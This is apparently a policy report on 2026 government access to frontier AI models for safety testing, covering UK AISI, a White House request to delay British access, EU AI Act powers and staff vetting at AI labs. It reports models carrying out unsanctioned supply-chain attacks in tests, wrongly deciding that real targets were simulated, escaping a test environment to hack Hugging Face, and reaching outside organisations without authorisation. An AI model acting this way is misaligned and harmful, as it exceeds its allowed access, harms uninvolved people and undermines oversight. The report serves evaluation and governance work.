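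Another 2026 evaluation tested whether a model would attack anyone outside the test without being asked. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI gave it hacking exercises and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Language models simulated everything Astra encountered, so no real system was at risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 percent of the simulations in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Astra invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

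The institute chose scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and switched off the classifiers meant to block it, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The comparison with older models is more informative, and ordinary customers could not have run the test behind it because they cannot switch off the classifiers.

Even without safeguards, this is black-box access. Less is public about how long the testers get. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the institute tested Astra in the same week that OpenAI released it. A few days may be enough to run Zero Energy, since one attempt can fit into a working day, but would not have been enough to build it.

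### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. UK AISI was not among them. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and others.

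This gap was more serious than a missed test of a public product because Mythos 5.1 was not on sale to the public. When a developer releases a model to everyone, British testers can at least open an account and test it with the safeguards on.

It is unclear how much choice Anthropic had. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the US government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. If the sources were right, Anthropic may have been unable, rather than unwilling, to add UK AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

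On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The same office clears trusted partners for early access.

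Politico based its report of the White House request on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The existence of the request is fairly well established, since officials on both sides acknowledged it, but its date and exact wording are not public.

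The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The first reason resembles what another official told Axios in June, that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems.

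It is unclear whether this had been the policy all along. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released that model on 3 September. Both facts would fit a rule of "America first, then Britain" if American officials had finished their own tests first. Britain would then have missed out in September because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before the institute's turn came. Alternatively, the White House may have adopted the rule, or begun to apply it strictly, only around the end of August.

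Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying; the company declined to comment. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI also declined to comment, and its actions are less clear. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test the 22 September models, but attributes this to reports that neither company had confirmed.

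| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | None at release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release, with cyber classifiers off |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld before release |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request; OpenAI's response unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested with cyber safeguards off; results published 1 December |

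### The reversal, and where access stands

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without running afoul of the White House. The Telegraph credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. As Butcher relays it, the decision covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only the first two.

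The evidence for the reversal comes from one newspaper and is weaker than the evidence for the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The credit given to Narayan also warrants a little caution, because his department had an interest in that version of events. He was due to give a speech the next day arguing that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves.

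The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with the Telegraph's story. UK AISI had a version of OpenAI's newest model without its cyber safeguards, which OpenAI does not sell to the public. But a public version was already out by then, and the results do not show whether the institute got its version before or after the release. Because the reversal was specifically about early access, the results only partially confirm the story at best.

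There is less evidence about Anthropic. The AI Security Institute wrote on 1 December that it expected to test other laboratories' frontier models in future. This may only mean that Zero Energy was new and the Institute tested OpenAI's models first. Still, nearly two months after the reported reversal, public results on the Institute's hardest test covered only one company.

At the start of December 2026, UK AISI was receiving OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, and the White House had reportedly stopped objecting to early access. Nothing public prevents the White House from objecting again, and it could do so without an order or public notice, as it did with its September request.

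### The case for an American first look

Washington had influence over these companies because they are American, but that alone does not justify using it to delay an ally.

The security argument is better. A model that can break into a well-built network will probably find flaws in American government systems too, and whoever tests it first learns about them first. A version without safeguards is also a serious hacking tool. UK AISI works closely with the NCSC, and through it with GCHQ, so lending the institute such a model comes close to lending it to a foreign intelligence service. An American official who trusts Britain could still want a few weeks to patch federal networks before anyone abroad has the model.

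However, GCHQ and the American National Security Agency have shared intelligence for decades, so it would be odd to trust GCHQ with intercepted messages but not with a model's answers. UK AISI can test a model without a copy of its weights by sending prompts to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off its account at any time. British hospitals and power companies also use much the same software as American ones, and British defenders cannot fix flaws in it while only Americans can use the models to look for them.

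The Americans can also cite UK AISI's own security record. In July, during one of the institute's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected with the test. The institute had given its AI agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later re-created the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people.

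Officials could fairly ask whether UK AISI should get the next model early after letting this happen. UK AISI seems to have had similar doubts, because it paused its most dangerous cyber tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluations around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. Because of the pause, early access to Mythos 5.1 at the start of September might not have led immediately to the hacking test that model most needed.

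But no report links the American request to the incident, and the official who defended the request to Politico did not mention the incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had comparable accidents in their own testing. Disqualifying every tester that had lost control of an agent would leave few organisations with the necessary skills in Britain or the United States.

The best reason to let Britain test American models is that it has the people and the money. CAISI has far less money and has reportedly stopped publishing its research. On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the request, UK AISI published its findings about Astra's supply-chain attacks. Without the British institute, outsiders would depend largely on developers' accounts of what their models can do, and on classified American benchmarks that outsiders cannot read.

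British testing also lets the two governments check their results against each other. The 2024 results on o1 show how far two competent teams can diverge on the same model, and a government that sees only one team's results will not notice. American officials benefit too, because British results make their findings more credible when the two agree and give them a warning before the release when they don't.

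### Can the two governments test in turn?

American officials could examine a model first and Britain could still test it before release, provided the developer waited for both. If the British testers had the 20 business days in Europe's code of practice, they would need a model due for release on 22 September by 25 August. If the Americans first took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, they would need it by 26 July.

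This is possible, but it requires a developer to hold back a finished product for about eight weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and OpenAI released its next two models 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, each company would have two or three models waiting at once. Either the testers would be studying versions that the developer was still changing, or the developer would have to freeze each model and fall behind its competitors.

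The British institute would probably have to accept less testing time. If it got only a week, roughly what it had with Sonnet 4.5, the Americans could start on 16 August without changing the release date. That schedule is more commercially realistic, but it would give the British testers only enough time to run evaluations they have already built, with little left to investigate surprising results. If the American review overran, the developer could either postpone its launch or skip the British test. Judging by Mythos 5.1, skipping the test is more likely.

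Testing in parallel would avoid most of this. Both governments could receive the model on the same day, run their own tests, and compare results before release, much as they did in 2024. If American officials need to patch their own systems first, they could ask for a fixed head start of a few days, after which the British institute would get access automatically. The September request reportedly set no deadline for the American review, so the British institute couldn't plan around it.

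Quick access to new American models matters because their advantage over freely available models does not last. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a one-month delay in access would take up a sizeable part of the time allied defenders have to study a new American model before a similar one is freely available.

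### Models that developers use before they release them

Even full access before release would come late for some dangers, because a developer's staff may already have been using the model for months. Neither the 2023 promises to Britain nor the American institute's 2024 agreements tied the start of testing to this internal use.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 targeted real people during a task that its operators thought they had contained, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Employees who give such a model internet access and a long task may run the same risk months before any government tester has seen it. Models could also be stolen well before release. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

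Britain's later agreements do not appear to close this gap. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provide for cooperation on security research in general terms, but do not require either company to report when its staff start using a new model. The research memorandum with Google DeepMind may come closer, since scientists who work together can study a model well before it becomes a product. But joint research is not an inspection, and it depends on what Google DeepMind chooses to share.

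Britain could try to fix this by law, for example by making early testing a condition of selling a model in the country. That would give UK AISI a stronger claim to test models meant for British customers. But the condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, and it would be difficult to apply to a model that a company in California was still using only internally.

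## The European Union and other allies

The European Union already has a law of the kind Britain might consider. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company built it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, whereas UK AISI can only ask developers for access.

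### What developers must report, and when

The Act sets its strictest rules for models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

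Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

| What the developer sends | Deadline | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model crosses the threshold | Two weeks after it does, or after the developer knows it will | AI Act |
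| The company's framework for managing severe risks | Five business days after the company confirms it | Code |
| A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report and the AI Office accepts its good faith | Code |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Code |

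Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate their computing needs before the main training run begins, so a company planning a very large model should notify the AI Office before the model exists. This requirement resembles the American reporting duty that President Trump revoked in 2025.

The report on risks and safeguards comes much later. A company that released a model on 22 September could send an interim report that day and the full one on 13 October. It doesn't have to wait for a reply, and it may redact whatever its own country's national-security laws require. The AI Office receives the company's assessment at about the time customers get the model, too late to run its own tests before release.

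### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of that article of the Act, gives the AI Office the power to test models. The Office may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it may start by discussing the company's own tests and safeguards. When the Commission formally requests access, it must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

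Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), such a request can include source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while someone is using it. Testers can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. This would be white-box access, which UK AISI and CAISI have no power to require. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that the company can't learn which weaknesses they were looking for.

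The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, or that answers a request for information with false or misleading material, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

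In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later, but it does not appear to have weakened the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 92, dated 27 July 2026, shows no changes. The amending law confirms that only the Commission supervises these models, and it extends the AI Office's responsibility for products built on them.

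### Do the powers reach unreleased models?

Article 92 does not mention release, but the Act as a whole excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could cite that exclusion if the AI Office asked to test a model still in training.

A developer's argument that the AI Act does not yet apply to its model is weaker once its staff start using the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. If an American company's engineers in Dublin use an unreleased frontier model to write code for the company's products, the AI Office could reasonably argue that the Act already applies. That argument is much harder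 to make if only engineers in San Francisco use the model, because the Act covers models placed on the market or put into service in the EU.

Under its July regulation, the Commission can also issue an urgent order to keep a model off the market just before launch, even if it has not opened formal proceedings. The order requires a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Since the AI Office may not have tested the model by then, that evidence would probably have to come from the company's own documents, a whistleblower or an incident. A company might argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it restrict a model's availability.

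The EU can require early notice and might be able to stop a release in an emergency, but it has no routine right to test every frontier model beforehand.

An American export order could make a lawful request from the Commission unenforceable in practice. Suppose the Commission demanded access to a model's weights after the US Commerce Department had sent the developer another letter like the one in June. The developer could break American law by giving European officials access, or face a European fine for refusing. It might withdraw the model from the European market, in which case it would lose customers but the Commission would lose much of its claim to test the model.

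### The first four months of enforcement

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers and that the requests covered security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

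Two accidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their house in order. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

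The steps that followed were milder. The AI Office demanded information about the two incidents because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

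Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The exclusion for testing before release is probably one obstacle, because the OpenAI agent was in a test when it escaped. The Commission could reply that a developer's duty to manage a model's risks covers loss of control during tests, at least once some version of the model is on sale in Europe. No court has decided between these readings, and the issue remains unresolved if a company answers the questions voluntarily.

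The Commission has used its power to request information, but there is no public sign that it has used Article 92 to access a model. In November, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament was still urging EU leaders to back the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The group also wanted the EU to have the power to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely largely on companies' own reports.

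A shortage of staff may explain some of the caution. The AI Office reportedly began enforcement with a team of 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, had recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, and the Commission may hire outside experts to run an evaluation. But someone still has to decide what to test and whether the results justify acting against a large company.

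### How ENISA got Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. UK AISI could test it, but EU institutions could not. Thirty MEPs demanded access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which advises member states and helps them defend their networks. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice.

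OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its latest model that month, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) also quotes Regnier's warning that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend the company told them it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on security arrangements. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. The concern is reasonable, since ENISA would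 be sending details of its own weak points to a foreign company's servers.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes ENISA as having been cut off by the American order of 12 June, but an ENISA official had confirmed earlier that month that the agency had no active access (Digital Watch, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The order seems to have interrupted a negotiation. Some early partners, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept Mythos Preview throughout, so organisations that had signed up in April were better off than those still negotiating in June.

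ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed this on 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the preview and about three months after the offer of access. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither side disclosed which safeguards were active. ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release.

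Anthropic made the offer and negotiated the terms with the Commission. The US government probably had some influence, because Anthropic was coordinating with it over foreign partners after the June order. However, the reports of ENISA's access do not describe any US approval.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect. The Commission described the access as the result of constructive engagement with Anthropic, and the power to evaluate models belongs to the AI Office, not ENISA. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless presents the case as an early example of the Act at work. The Act may have helped, because a company that expects a compulsory request has a reason to agree to access voluntarily, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

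The Commission might have been able to insist on access to the model underlying Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was not on general sale in Europe, but Fable 5, which Anthropic built on the same model, was. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's life, so the AI Office could argue that selling Fable 5 in Europe entitled it to examine the underlying model with the safeguards off. The argument would be weaker for Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had trained it separately, because the company offered that version only to American organisations.

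### Other institutes and the international network

Other allies have safety institutes as well, most of them founded in 2024. Their documented work consists mainly of agreements and joint exercises.

| Country | Institute | Documented cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Founded February 2024 | Joint tests with other institutes; cooperation memorandum with Anthropic, October 2025 |
| South Korea | Founded November 2024 | Joint tests; a law in force since January 2026 also makes developers of the largest models assess risks and report to the government |
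| Canada | Founded November 2024 | Joint tests |
| Singapore | Designated in 2024, at a university research centre | Helped lead the joint tests, including one in ten languages |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Government joined tests before the institute existed; 2026 memorandum with Anthropic on sharing findings and joint evaluations |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Works through Indian universities and research bodies; not a founding member of the international network |

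None of these entries is evidence of government access to a model before release. A memorandum on joint evaluations may lead to such access, as Britain's did, but a developer can also meet its terms by discussing results or testing a model already released. South Korea's law comes closest to the European approach, but a duty to report risks does not require developers to let officials run their own tests.

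The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore belong to an international network, along with government bodies from Australia, Britain, France, Kenya, the United States and the EU. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members renamed it in December 2025 to include measurement and evaluation in its name. They share testing methods, research and the results of joint exercises. Sharing these is useful because small changes in a test can alter its result, and because an institute in Singapore may notice failures in Malay or Tamil that American testers would miss.

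Membership in the network does not give members access to models. If Anthropic gives UK AISI an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, the network does not entitle Canada to see the model or even the results. The members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in their first exercise and models from Mistral and Google in the next. All were open-weight models, so the exercises could improve the members' methods without any developer having to grant early access.

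Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the November letter asked EU leaders to support. The Commission is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Either the board or the agreement could eventually set common rules for access, but both would need American cooperation to secure early access to American models.

### Could allies manage without American models?

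Some Europeans were looking for alternatives to American models before the June order. By early June the French bank BNP Paribas had expanded its partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, to prepare for attacks using models like Mythos. The order strengthened the case for such arrangements by showing that an American official could remove a service from every foreign customer in an evening. The Commission kept negotiating for the American models. It is also working with ENISA on a plan for access to advanced AI, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. European testers using the platform would still need developers to supply the models.

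A domestic model would solve part of the problem. A European bank running a Mistral model on its own servers could keep searching its software for flaws whatever the US government decided. A European government could also inspect the model without asking an American company. But if the domestic model is less capable, the bank will miss flaws that an attacker with a better model can find. Catching up would require a great deal of money and computing power, and much of that computing power would come from American-designed chips that are subject to export controls.

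Open-weight models are cheaper to adopt, and nobody can switch off a copy a government has downloaded. Testers can also study the weights for as long as they like. UK AISI found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, would appear between October and January. ENISA, which got access to Mythos 5 in September, would therefore have had it for perhaps one to four months before an open-weight equivalent appeared, compared with four to seven months if it had received the model in June.

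The two open-weight models behind that finding were Chinese. A ministry can run one without sending data to China, but it would have trouble proving that the model had no hidden flaws, and Chinese developers might stop publishing their best work. Attackers also get an open-weight model on the same day as defenders, so defenders don't get the head start that early access to a restricted model would give them.

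A government would also learn little from either alternative about the American models its citizens use. The AI Office could test Mistral's best model thoroughly and still not know whether OpenAI's next agent would escape from a test and break into a European company. To find out, it would need access to the OpenAI model, preferably before release, and the AI Act does not clearly grant that access.

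## Vetting the people who work at AI companies

Testing a model doesn't stop an employee from copying its secrets, so governments and AI companies have also begun to look more closely at who works on frontier models. Their checks range from ordinary ones, such as calling a previous employer, to ones used to vet people who handle military secrets, such as asking about relatives in China. The few recorded insider cases give some idea of which checks would help.

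### The Google engineer

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence at his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include any model weights.

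Around June 2022, Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power. But his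 proven ties were to Chinese companies, not the government, which is why the charges failed, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Chhabria described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In April 2025, long before the trial, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). On 1 September 2026 he sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus a day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former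 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A background check in 2019 would almost certainly have missed Ding, because he began stealing three years later, when a start-up was courting him. A later check that asked about outside jobs might have worked, if he had answered honestly or someone had looked him up in Chinese company records. Monitoring had the best chance of catching him, but the 2024 indictment alleged that he disguised what he was taking by pasting text from Google's files into a notes application, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. It also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Google eventually detected and reported the theft, but by then the copying had gone on for about eleven months.

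### A bug at OpenAI, and lawsuits between companies

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. He faced a charge of secretly installing a recording device, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), which relies on the FBI and the company. Officials believe he wanted to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that he is a 35-year-old Saudi national and that OpenAI fired him. He had joined the company in 2025, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026).

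These accusations are unproven. The charge, as the Associated Press summarised it, concerns the device and doesn't name a government behind it, though later press coverage grouped the case with state espionage. A competitor or an investor might also pay for such recordings. If the engineer did plant the bug, a thorough check in 2025 might have found something if he took the job for that purpose, but it would have come too early if he decided on it later. Regularly searching meeting rooms for hidden devices would help in either case.

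AI companies also accuse each other of spying. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and according to Fortune, Apple's claims include stolen laptops, data breaches, "secret moles" and recruitment as a form of espionage. In the summer of 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who, it said, copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, which denied the accusations.

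Vetting for foreign influence would not have helped prevent the theft xAI alleged, since the supposed beneficiary was another American company. Limits on what departing engineers can copy would be more relevant. A company that hires from a competitor could also ask new staff to confirm that they have brought no files with them, though this would mainly protect the competitor.

Hiring checks are most useful against applicants who lie about who they are. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic wrote in a financial filing that such people had targeted it and that it expected more of them. To catch them, a company only has to establish that the applicant is the person named on the passport and did the work on the résumé, which is much easier than predicting whether a loyal employee will still be loyal in three years.

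### How many of the researchers come from abroad

Any policy on foreign staff would affect a large share of the field. The best available figures come from two research groups, both cited by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 percent of leading researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. MacroPolo found that 38 percent of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. It also found that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions.

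Neither group measured the staff of frontier AI companies, which don't publish figures on nationality. Both also count people by birthplace or education, while export law and the clearance system use citizenship and immigration status. A researcher who was born in Beijing and became an American citizen in 2015 is part of the 70 percent, and an Ohio native with a doctorate from Oxford might be too, but neither is a foreign person under the export rules. A ban on foreign persons would therefore shut out fewer than 70 percent of researchers, perhaps far fewer, but nobody outside the companies knows the figure.

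### What the companies do now

Most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from the companies or from people familiar with their plans. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

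Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Its advisory council on national security includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced models has a building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

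Separate buildings and rooms are a form of compartmented access, in which each employee can reach only the information their work requires. An engineer who improves a company's chatbot does not need the training recipe for the next model. Compartments limit how much she could steal and leave investigators with fewer people to question after a leak. But researchers learn a lot from one another's failed experiments, and compartments make that harder.

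These measures suggest that security has tightened since the first public warnings. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* (2024) criticised AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than a defence project. War on the Rocks (August 2025) still quoted an assessment that the leading laboratories were "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". It cited a report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy with unusual inside access, which described vulnerabilities at every stage of developing a model. Hiring former spies does not show that a security programme works, and no outside body has published a test of how well any of these companies would detect an employee who was copying secrets.

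### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, offers a standard for such a test. It defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should usually be able to stop. Insiders first appear explicitly at the third level. The last column of the table shows what each kind of attacker implies for staff.

| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop | Resulting risk from staff |
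|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Weak passwords and other carelessness |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Employees who fall for a convincing scam |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An employee who steals for money or out of resentment |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | An employee whom a foreign service has bribed, threatened or placed |
| 5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority | Patient agents in the most trusted jobs, possibly several at once |

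RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired among the ways to steal a model. It advises all frontier companies to keep the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people who may access them, and run a programme against insider threats. At the first two of RAND's security levels, training and basic identity checks deal with most of the danger from staff. From the third level on, the company also has to vet people with access to the weights and watch for unusual behaviour. At the top two levels, it has to assume that vetting will sometimes fail, so it needs systems in which no employee can copy the weights alone.

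A separate RAND study looked at the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, where regulators or industry bodies enforce common security standards. They adopted those standards because they believed the market alone would not produce enough security. The same reasoning seems to apply to personnel vetting. A company that spends two months checking a researcher may lose her to a competitor that does it in two days. Part of the benefit of careful vetting also goes to the country rather than the company that pays for it.

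### What employment law allows

American companies cannot simply refuse to hire anyone who worries them. Two federal laws matter most, and they protect different groups of workers.

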